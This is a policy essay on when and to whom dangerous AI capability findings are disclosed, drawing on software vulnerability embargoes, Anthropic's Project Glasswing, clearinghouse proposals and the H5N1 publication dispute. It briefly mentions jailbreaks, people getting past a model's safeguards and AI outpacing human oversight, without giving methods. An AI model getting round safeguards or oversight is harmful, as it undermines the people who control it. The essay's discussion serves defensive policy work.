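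A more useful result from the same study is that the first attack came after 16 days on average when a flaw was published with its patch, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. This is probably because attackers can study a patch to work out what it repairs. AI safeguards could give information away in the same way. A developer that announces a new filter for a narrow class of biology questions also tells misusers which questions matter.

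*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used far more data, with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. The study compared flaws that finders announced publicly right away with flaws that finders first reported privately. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws began sooner and spread to more firms, but ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. In LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra take the earlier end as a sign that public announcements also made defenders act faster.

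For ordinary cybercrime, a shorter wave of attacks that starts earlier may be no worse than a longer one that starts later. This reasoning fails for a danger such as a biological weapon, because a single early success could be a catastrophe even if further attempts soon stopped.

How much the finder publishes matters as well as when. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, produced with the security company Kenna, used data from nearly 500 organisations to study exploit code (working programs that use a flaw). When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Defenders also took about ten days longer to fix those flaws, contrary to the argument that early release makes them hurry. Flaws with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as other exploited flaws, though this is probably partly because people write exploits for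 the flaws that attackers most want.

Google Project Zero argues that its own publications help attackers very little. An attack on a modern system usually needs several flaws in a row, and the team typically publishes only one of them. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. This is plausible and compatible with the Kenna data, because a partial description takes much more work to use than a finished attack program. But the method behind a capability finding is often closer to the finished program, since a prompt that draws dangerous instructions out of a model may work for anyone who copies it.

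### What AI has changed by 2026

Attackers were getting faster before AI could do much of the work for them. Charrier and Weiner (2024), of the security firm Mandiant, estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* that the average time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Working out the flaw from the patch and writing a program to exploit it is a coding task, so better coding models will probably shorten this time further. Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch before publishing details so that users can install it, but the wait protects fewer users if attackers need only the patch.

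The number of known flaws has also risen sharply. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws, so defenders now have twice as many to deal with urgently.

The main deadlines have stayed much the same, but AI has put far more strain on the people who have to meet them. Anthropic follows the industry's convention for flaws its models find, publishing after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch. Big Sleep, Google's AI project for finding flaws, now gives the same early notices as Project Zero, as Willis explained.

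#### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 around a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced at once that the model was a leap forward in hacking ability, but withheld it from general use. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave selected organisations, including twelve major technology partners, access so they could secure their software. It kept the individual flaws the model found under the usual embargo.

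Anthropic lists the candidate flaws that its models find, and people check them before a maintainer hears about them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reports that more than 90% of the 1,752 serious candidates that the company and six outside firms had assessed by May were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that its staff then contact maintainers according to how severe the flaws are and how many reports the maintainers already have.

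By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Maintainers had fixed 97 of them. They had fixed 75 of 530 flaws of high or critical severity, according to longform.social. VulnCheck later made its own critical count from Anthropic's public ledger, and Infosecurity Magazine reported updated numbers in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

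| Count in 2026 | Found by Anthropic's models | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, all severities | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| May, high or critical only | 6,202 | 530 | 75 |
| VulnCheck, after July | 26,153 | 2,096, plus those fixed | 202 |
| VulnCheck, as reported in November | – | 4,866, plus those fixed | 217 |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes in May. The 90 days had not yet run out, some maintainers had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair software were already overloaded. The 90 days for the flaws reported in May had ended by 20 August, so the first reason no longer applied to them in November. Even if all 217 recorded fixes were for those flaws, they would cover only 14% of them. Unannounced patches could account for some of the rest, but overload is probably the main cause.

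Project Zero took about eleven years to report 2,131 flaws, many of them to large companies with security teams. A deadline can make a company reassign its engineers, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a deadline doesn't give them more free time. If Anthropic published every unpatched flaw on day 90, the timing would also be bad, since Mitra and Ransbotham found that public announcements help attackers most when there are many flaws to deal with at once. Anthropic's practice of spacing out its reports is sensible, though attackers can still exploit flaws in the queue if they find them independently.

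Announcing the capability early gave everyone a reason to prepare, but outsiders could check little of the claim. Anthropic acknowledged that the embargo makes published flaws lag behind what its models can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws.

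Defenders had only 63 days between Anthropic's launch of Glasswing and its release of a model of the same class for general use. That model, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The flaws reported in late May still had more than two months of embargo left, and anyone who got past the safeguards could have used the new model to look for them.

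### Where the comparison with software fails

A dangerous AI capability often can't be patched, so hospitals, software maintainers and companies that make DNA to order have to prepare their own defences. If the danger is a general skill at hacking, almost every organisation has to defend itself, and most will learn of the danger only when the public does. A long embargo would mainly protect the few organisations told in advance.

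The finder of a software flaw is also usually independent of the vendor. Project Zero can threaten to publish a flaw in a vendor's software because the vendor doesn't control Project Zero. When a developer tests its own model, nobody outside the company has that power unless a law or an outside tester's contract grants it.

In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, a deadline works because publication is bad for the vendor. But news of a hacking capability can also serve as advertising, so a deadline for publishing it may put little pressure on a developer. A deadline for publishing the state of the developer's safeguards would create much more pressure.

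Open weights make most embargoes pointless, since anyone with a copy can run the same tests. Any private preparation therefore has to happen before the weights are released. If testers discover a dangerous capability only after the release, they should still keep the method private, but hiding the danger mainly stops defenders from learning what others can discover.

Even a closed model doesn't stay unique for long. Google Project Zero sets deadlines partly because attackers independently find many of the same flaws as researchers. The equivalent in AI is a rival's next model reaching the same level. If Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, a developer keeping pace with the trend would have caught up in roughly seven months, and a close competitor sooner. Keeping the capability secret could hardly have helped much after that.

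### What should end an embargo

Since there may be no patch to wait for, the embargo should end when specific defenders have finished specific preparations. The developer and the overseer would have to list both at the start. The preparations might include patches for the flaws that the tests exposed, for a finding about hacking, or better screening of DNA orders, for one about biology. In either case, they should include an outside red team's test of the developer's safeguards. "When the model is safe" would be a useless condition, because nobody could say when the developer had met it.

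If nobody can name a preparation that needs secrecy, there should be no embargo. When a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Google Project Zero follows similar reasoning and publishes the details without waiting for the deadline. With Astra, the general finding did not need secrecy either, although the two software flaws had to be repaired confidentially.

Other events should also end the embargo, because they leave little to protect:

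| Event | When to publish the fact and severity |
|---|---|
| Defenders complete the listed preparations | At once |
| Someone uses the capability to cause harm | Within seven days |
| The finding leaks | At once, with corrections to whatever the leak got wrong |
| The developer releases the model or its weights | By the time of release |
| Another developer announces a similar capability | Within seven days, unless a listed preparation still depends on secrecy |
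| The outer limit arrives | At once, with a list of unfinished preparations |

The seven days for actual harm come from the software policies. The other entries are judgements, and the one about rival developers is the most debatable. Two models with similar scores may have different weaknesses, so a competitor's announcement doesn't always make public everything that should be withheld.

An outer limit is necessary because some preparations will never be finished. A hospital may lack the money for new equipment, or a developer may keep finding more safeguards to test. Without a limit, the developer could choose its own date, like the vendors that took six months over a repair. The July FRONTIER text has this problem because its exception for confidential releases could delay publication forever.

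Ninety days is a reasonable limit, with a single extension to 120 in exceptional cases. Software vendors have met a 90-day deadline most of the time. The Zero Day Initiative gives them 120 days, which is also the longest delay the SEC's rule on cyberattacks allows for national security. No study shows that 90 days is better than 45 for a capability finding. A shorter limit may suit findings about hacking, where rivals are catching up quickly and almost everyone needs to prepare. The case for using the full period is stronger for findings about biology, where a few companies and agencies can do much of the useful work in private.

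When the deadline arrives, the developer should publish that the capability exists and how severe it is, but need not publish the method. Project Zero can publish technical details as a penalty because the harm is usually small and falls partly on the vendor's reputation. Publishing instructions that help someone make a weapon would punish the public for the developer's delay. It would be better to embarrass whoever was late. Project Zero labels a flaw "Deadline-Exceeded" when the vendor misses its date, and an AI notice could similarly name the unfinished preparations and who was responsible for them.

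The overseer could also follow Project Zero's practice of giving early notice by announcing within a week that it had agreed to an embargo and when the embargo would end, without describing the finding. Naming the company might reveal too much, because there are only a few frontier developers, but the overseer could publish the number of embargoes in force and their end dates. Journalists and legislators would then know when to expect disclosure, and could ask why if none came.

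## Deciding who is told, and in what order

An embargo needs a list of the people who may know about the finding. If the list is too short, some people who could prepare won't know they need to, but every addition makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation on the list has an independent 1% chance of leaking during the embargo. The finding will stay secret about 90% of the time with ten organisations, but only 37% of the time with a hundred.

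The usual approach is tiered disclosure, in which different audiences get different levels of detail about the same finding. A hundred organisations might learn that a capability exists, while only five learn how the testers elicited it. Two papers from 2024 describe such designs. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a central office that passes findings on to defenders. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers sort information by type and send each type to a different group.

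### What each audience can do

A regulator can order more tests, hold up a release or fine the developer. For most of this it needs only the finding, its severity and an account of the safeguards, as long as it can ask for the method when it doubts the result. Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient to have good information security, technical competence, the power and resources to act, and independence. Few bodies have all four, and a regulator with legal powers but no AI specialists may file the report away without acting on it.

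Government testing institutes tend to have the specialists but not the powers. They can repeat a test and compare the result with classified knowledge of weapons that the developer lacks. To do this they need the full method and often a version of the model without its safeguards, so a leak from an institute could be very damaging. However, they can pass on their conclusions without that detail. On 29 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The passages Burnham quoted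 would not help an attacker.

An independent evaluator, such as METR, can say publicly that a developer's reasoning is weak, but it usually depends on the developer for the test results, internal documents and frank conversations with staff that it needs. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle a disagreement between an evaluator and a company about how serious a finding is. A rule could at least require the developer to send the overseer the evaluator's view along with its own.

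Defenders of exposed systems often need to know little beyond their own weak points. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, typically screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. If a model can design a dangerous protein that resembles none of them, these companies need to know that the comparison fails, but most don't need the design. Even a limited warning is hard to keep secret when it must reach many defenders. A finding about hacking might concern every hospital and water company in the country.

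Other developers can run the same test on their own models if they have the questions and the scoring, and they seldom need the answers. But they might also use the information to copy the capability. O'Brien and colleagues also found that companies were unsure whether sharing test results would break competition law.

A legislature can change the law, fund an overseer or ask why the overseer did nothing. To do this, it needs to know a finding's severity, the trend and the overseer's response, but almost never the method. Politicians may leak a finding or use it for political advantage. But if they hear nothing, they can't tell whether the disclosure rule they passed is working.

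The public usually has to wait longest, but people eventually need to know that a dangerous capability was found and how severe it is, so that they can protect themselves and judge those who were told earlier.

### A clearinghouse for findings

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, research and civil society. Their design, based loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, has three roles. A finder discovers the capability, a coordinator receives the report, and defenders act on it. Finders include the developer, evaluators it hires, government testers and independent researchers. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and DNA makers.

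The coordinator would preferably be a US government office. It would identify the kind of danger a report describes and send the report to a working group for that danger, led by an agency with expertise in the field. The groups would cover chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, manipulation, and models that act outside human control. If no agency had the right expertise, the coordinator would remain responsible for the problem until one did. Reports of a threat to hundreds of lives or more would go to the President and the National Security Council.

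The design works only if attackers don't yet know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Otherwise they can use it before anyone has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the coordinator to limit who learns of it early to those who need to know, and Congress to set reporting deadlines for developers.

Two invented cases illustrate the process. In one, a developer discovers partway through training that its model is much better than earlier ones at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

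In the other case, academics test a biological design tool before its release and find that it can help design new viruses. They tell the company, which must tell the coordinator. The Department of Defense or the health department leads the response and confirms the finding in a laboratory. Officials ask the company to restrict access, and DNA makers develop screening that doesn't rely on resemblance to known pathogens. The defenders expect the early report to give them only 6 to 12 months before others can build a similar tool.

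The office would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate $8 million a year for 15 staff, who would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each person would average more than one report a week, which seems manageable if most are routine but not if many need laboratory work.

They also want a common scale for deciding which reports to escalate, because one official might use "high" for a danger that could kill ten people and another for one that could kill a thousand. Some of their experts worried that a system designed to catch sudden jumps would miss a capability that grew gradually. Anthropic's factor of two was a danger of this kind.

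The cyber case now looks too optimistic. Project Glasswing followed a similar plan, except that Anthropic chose the defenders instead of the government. Maintainers were too overloaded to fix most of the flaws. Besides a clearinghouse to send reports to the right people, the plan needs someone to pay for the repairs.

### Differential disclosure

Kolt and colleagues call their approach differential disclosure. It sorts information into three types:

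| Type | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data, computing power, planned uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, staff screening | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

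Developers would receive information only if they also contributed their own, so that none could benefit from rivals' openness while staying silent. If the scheme were voluntary, each developer might also pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Reports to rivals and outside experts could leave out the developer's name, although readers might guess it from the tests. Governments would see the name, but a developer could send a sensitive finding to only some agencies.

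This would address the fear of losing trade secrets well, but it would do less about the fear of misuse. In Kolt and colleagues' example list of biological information, the training data goes only to governments, while the techniques testers used to bring out dangerous abilities also go to rival developers and outside experts. Those techniques are the part of a finding most useful to an attacker. A rule could keep the three types but also sort details by how much each would help someone cause harm.

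Another drawback of the reciprocity principle is that a developer that refuses to take part, and may be careless in other ways, would be the last to hear that models like its own were dangerous. An overseer should be able to warn it anyway, without naming the source.

The two designs complement each other reasonably well. Kolt and colleagues say little about hospitals, DNA synthesis companies and other defenders outside the AI industry, who are central to the clearinghouse. O'Brien and colleagues focus on getting reports into government and out to defenders, and give less detail on what rival developers should receive. Neither design lists legislatures as a separate recipient.

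### What exists in 2026

No country has built the clearinghouse. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. The Under Secretary in the July FRONTIER text could do the coordinator's job if the bill passed.

Sharing between companies has gone further. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025, its members signed an information-sharing agreement that covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into models, and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. These capabilities include help with weapons, offensive hacking and models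 acting autonomously, so the agreement covers most findings of dangerous capabilities.

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information of all three kinds, and gives collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. These are the easiest things to share, because nobody loses a competitive advantage when a jailbreak is fixed. It is harder to tell whether any member has promptly told its rivals about a dangerous new capability. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member, so the agreement also does not cover the companies behind the best open-weight models.

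A Frontier Model Forum issue brief (2026) suggests that a developer may choose to brief a government agency on a new capability or on early red-team findings. Such briefings can be informal and depend on what both sides agree is useful. This is quick and flexible, and a company can give an early warning without worrying about the exact wording of a form. But an agency can't enforce an informal understanding and may never learn what the company left out.

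Government testing has the same weakness. The Foreign Office stated in a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Yet Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Both can be true because the testing is voluntary. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. Because the institute needs companies' permission to test their models, it has a reason not to upset them.

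The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but decided not to publish it. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but keeping the whole framework secret makes it hard for outsiders to tell which dangers officials are looking for.

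### Restricted circulation in practice

Software security has had many embargoes with small recipient lists, and some went wrong in ways that an AI rule could avoid.

#### Spectre and Meltdown

Google's researchers told chip makers about the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws in June 2017. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but programmers who had not been told noticed odd, hurried changes to Linux's public code and worked out much of the problem. The press reported the story by 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

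Intel told a small group of customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, about flaws in its chips before it told the US government, according to *Intel Warned Chinese Companies of Chip Flaws Before U.S. Government* (McMillan and Lin, 2018) in The Wall Street Journal. Staff at the US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government earlier because it had no sign that attackers were using them.

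No evidence emerged that China had misused the information, but American officials had lost months they could have used to protect their own systems. CERT/CC, which normally coordinates this kind of disclosure, hadn't known either. It first publicly advised replacing the affected processors, which was impractical for almost everyone, but soon advised installing updates instead. Smaller cloud companies also started preparing months later than their largest competitors.

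Intel sensibly chose to tell the companies that could help build or test a repair. But a company choosing recipients will naturally think of its partners and big customers first. An AI rule should require the developer to tell its overseer no later than it tells any outside company, so that the overseer can ask who else needs to know.

#### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software and network equipment there to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. That is a day shorter than the three days suggested above for AI findings, but the problem is who receives the reports after the ministry does.

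In *Sleight of Hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the ministry shares reports with China's national cyber emergency centre, which shares them with partners. Those partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, and a university and a security company with past links to military hacking. The flaws may still have no patch at that point, so a report meant for defenders can help attackers exploit them.

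Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that hackers based in China had used more previously unknown flaws over the preceding year, and judged that the rule was a likely reason. This is weak evidence on its own, because the hackers may have become better at finding flaws, and Microsoft could not see which reports reached them. There is stronger evidence about who receives the reports than about what the recipients do with them.

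The rule also discourages people from telling defenders first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division privately warned the volunteers who maintain Log4j, a component used in a huge number of programs, about one of the worst flaws in years. Only they could fix it at the source. The ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly told the ministry too.

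Any government that both defends and attacks computer systems, including the American one, is tempted to use reported findings for attack. O'Brien and colleagues would sometimes send biological findings to the Department of Defense, which is reasonable given its laboratories but could alarm other countries. A disclosure law should limit the use of reports to protection and keep the methods they describe away from offensive units.

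#### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft gives security companies advance notice of flaws so they can update their products before attackers study the patch. In July 2025 attackers broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at more than 400 organisations. Microsoft blamed groups based in China. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said that companies in the advance-notice programme had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempted attacks on 7 July, a day before it released its patches.

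The timing made people suspect a leak but doesn't prove one, because a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May and others could have found it independently. Microsoft investigated, and Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had restricted the programme for companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies would no longer get working demonstration code, only a general written description at the same time as the patch.

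Microsoft reduced the risk without first proving who had leaked. It looked at what each recipient might be legally required to pass on, and cut both the detail and the advance notice it gave. It had also had a clear warning in 2012, when it expelled a Chinese company from the same programme for leaking. An AI overseer could set such limits from the beginning, because telling a recipient that must hand findings to its government amounts to telling that government.

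### Who is left out

#### A parliamentary committee

British MPs have mostly had to ask for information after events became public. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face break-in, asking what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions for the companies, including whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents.

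On 27 November the chair of the business committee, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

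Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger, at least in principle. White's reasons are about what rivals would do with the information, and a committee of MPs is not a rival. Telling a select committee still carries some risk, because these committees do leak and their members do not normally have security clearance. Parliament already handles this problem for spying through its Intelligence and Security Committee, which reads classified material and whose members are bound by the Official Secrets Act. A few MPs could read an AI report under similar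 rules, in a secure room and without taking copies.

The committee can formally demand documents but has little practical means of forcing an American company to hand them over. A disclosure law could avoid this by having the overseer brief named legislators, so that they wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. A country without a major developer would have to get the information from its own testing institute or an allied government.

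#### Staff who talk to evaluators

Much of what an outside evaluator learns comes from conversations. Staff can mention a test that went badly, or a worry that isn't in any report. These informal channels are fast, but it is often unclear what people are allowed to say.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

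The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't show what the researchers told METR or which rules they allegedly broke, so an outsider can't decide who is right. Either account is a reason for clearer rules. If OpenAI is right, staff were passing sensitive information through a channel without adequate controls. If the researchers are right, a company can close an informal channel whenever it becomes inconvenient. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff may now tell evaluators less.

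California's whistleblower protection doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator, so it would be of limited help. A disclosure rule could require each developer to agree in writing with its evaluator on which staff may talk to the evaluator, what they may share and how to share it securely. Staff who kept to the agreement would have legal protection, and the evaluator could tell the overseer if the developer cut off contact.

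### A workable order

The order below combines the clearinghouse with tiers based on misuse. Apart from the deadlines already discussed, the times are judgements, and an overseer should be able to shorten them.

| Audience | When | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer and government testing institute | Within three days, or 24 hours for immediate danger | Fact and provisional severity; the method through a secure channel if the institute will repeat the test |
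| Independent evaluator already working with the developer | At the same time | Results, and the method if its agreement allows |
| Defenders who must complete a listed preparation | As soon as the overseer approves the list, or at once for a flaw they must repair | Only what their own preparation requires |
| Named legislators | Within two weeks | Fact, severity, end date of the embargo and the kinds of organisation that know |
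| Other frontier developers | Within 30 days | Fact, severity and a safe version of the test |
| Public | At the end of the embargo, at most 90 days or exceptionally 120 | Fact and severity |

The overseer should keep a dated record of everyone who receives the finding and how much of it each received. The record would help trace a leak, enforce a ban on trading shares and show whether large customers had heard before the hospitals. Defenders doing the same job should hear about it on the same day, so that early warning doesn't become a commercial favour.

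Other developers should be told fairly late because they are the most able to copy a capability. The overseer should warn them sooner if their own models are probably dangerous already, or if a developer is about to release its model's weights.

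## Deciding what to leave out of the public version

When an embargo ends, the public should learn that the capability exists and how severe it is, while the method stays private. Much of a report is harder to classify. Test questions, detailed scores and extracts from the model's answers help outsiders judge a finding, but some of them would also help people misuse the capability. Laws such as SB 53 let a developer cut material to protect public safety, but don't specify how to tell which material is dangerous.

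### Eight levels of detail

A report on a finding usually contains eight kinds of information. The table runs from the safest to the most hazardous.

| Content | What a misuser gains | What an overseer or critic loses without it | Already public? | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a finding exists | A reason to try | Any chance to ask about it | Rarely | Publish |
| Domain | A direction to search in | Knowledge of who should prepare | Often, if the domain is broad | Name the broad domain |
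| Severity | A sense of whether the effort is worthwhile | The means to judge the response | Rarely | Publish with the baseline and the uncertainty |
| Test design | Hints about which skills matter | The chance to spot a bad test | Yes, for standard benchmarks | Describe the test but keep the questions private |
| Scores | The best model to use, or the best step to use it for | A check on the claimed severity | Sometimes | Give totals and withhold risky breakdowns |
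| Elicitation method | A way to get the same performance | Evidence that the result is too low or too high | In general terms | Describe the effort but not the recipe |
| Transcripts | Prompts that work, with parts of the answer | A sense of what the scores mean | Rarely | Withhold, apart from harmless extracts |
| The harmful output itself | The very help that the test measured | Little that an expert's assessment couldn't supply | Perhaps in pieces | Withhold |

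An overseer can ask for the fuller version in confidence, so cuts to the public version mostly affect outside critics. The developer should go through the report item by item, because the order in the table is only a starting point. Publishing a separate score for each step of a long task can be more dangerous than describing the test, because someone planning misuse can see which steps to hand to the model. A domain as broad as "biology" is usually safe to name, but a particular agent or type of target may not be.

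Even if a detail is already public in an obscure journal, a report that picks it out and confirms that it matters saves a misuser the search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest asking how much the information adds to what is already widely available. They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous one to publish. A developer can check by giving a colleague who didn't work on the tests an hour to look for the detail. If the colleague can't find it, the developer should treat it as new.

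Details that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination, so someone should read the finished report as a whole, alongside earlier reports on the same model, and ask what a misuser could work out from all of it.

Publishing a less precise version of a finding is often better than cutting it. Suppose 60 novices attempt a planning exercise in biology, half with the model and half with a search engine, and the group with the model scores 30 points higher. The developer could publish all of that and leave out the names of the steps, the score for each step and the prompts that worked best. A critic could still object that 30 people per group is too few. To describe the elicitation, the developer can state how many hours the testers spent, what kinds of tools they used and whether the safeguards were on, which is enough for readers to recognize a half-hearted test.

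### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more

The items in the middle of the table are the difficult ones. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a way to assess them, based on whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it independently or hearing it elsewhere, and whether they could use it. For defenders, it also matters whether an adequate defence exists and how easily it can spread.

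Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to find it. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause harm, 100 of them could use a particular detail, and ten of those would discover it without help. Publishing it enables the other 90 to use it. AI may be widening this zone, because a model that explains technical papers to novices increases the number of people who can use what they read. The argument that nobody dangerous would understand the material is a weaker defence of publication than it was in 2020.

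In software, the answers to these questions often favour publication. Attackers find many flaws independently, and vendors can usually fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers overnight. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people in AI have borrowed this conclusion from computer security and that it may not hold for AI research.

Publishing details to help defenders can fail in biology, where a new vaccine or drug takes far longer to develop than a typical software patch. Somebody then has to manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Even if publication helps a thousand defenders and only one attacker, the attacker may finish before the defenders do.

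Openness has defensive benefits in biology too. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a genetic change to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, allowed it to kill vaccinated mice. Some experts thought publishing this only created a danger. Others, as Lewis and colleagues recount, thought the paper helped the security field by showing that vaccines alone might not be enough, and the paper prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

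Lewis and colleagues argue that whether to publish depends partly on who the attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably already know anything that is easy to discover, so defenders gain more from publication. Publishing even an easy discovery is risky when attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have made it themselves. Many unskilled people can use popular chatbots, so few elicitation methods in biology are likely to be safe to publish. A hacking method that depends on a single flaw may become safe to publish once most users have installed the patch.

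### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely spread to people but killed more than half of those it infected. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts.

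In December the board recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board had never recommended this before and had no legal power to insist on it.

The omitted details were also useful to defenders. Health officials who monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for, and many of them worked in countries where the virus was circulating. The journals' editors agreed to consider redacted versions only if there was a way to give the full details to the researchers and surveillance teams who needed them (NSABB, *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, 2012). The government began looking for a way to do this, but when the board met again on 29 March 2012, officials said they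 still hadn't found one.

They had little existing policy to work with. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, US policy since 1985 had provided only for open publication or classification, and it was impractical to classify work that scientists had done in the open. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* mentions another obstacle, the American and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information.

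At the March meeting the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that knowing the mutations could help surveillance, and that withholding the papers could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's data would still directly help someone who wanted to misuse it, and that surveillance systems were too weak to benefit from it soon.

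People disagreed about what had changed the board's mind. One member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board "found out they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency wanted to run one. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka believed the members had come to understand the research's value for public health. Michael Osterholm, another member, accused the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of slanting the meeting's agenda, which the NIH denied.

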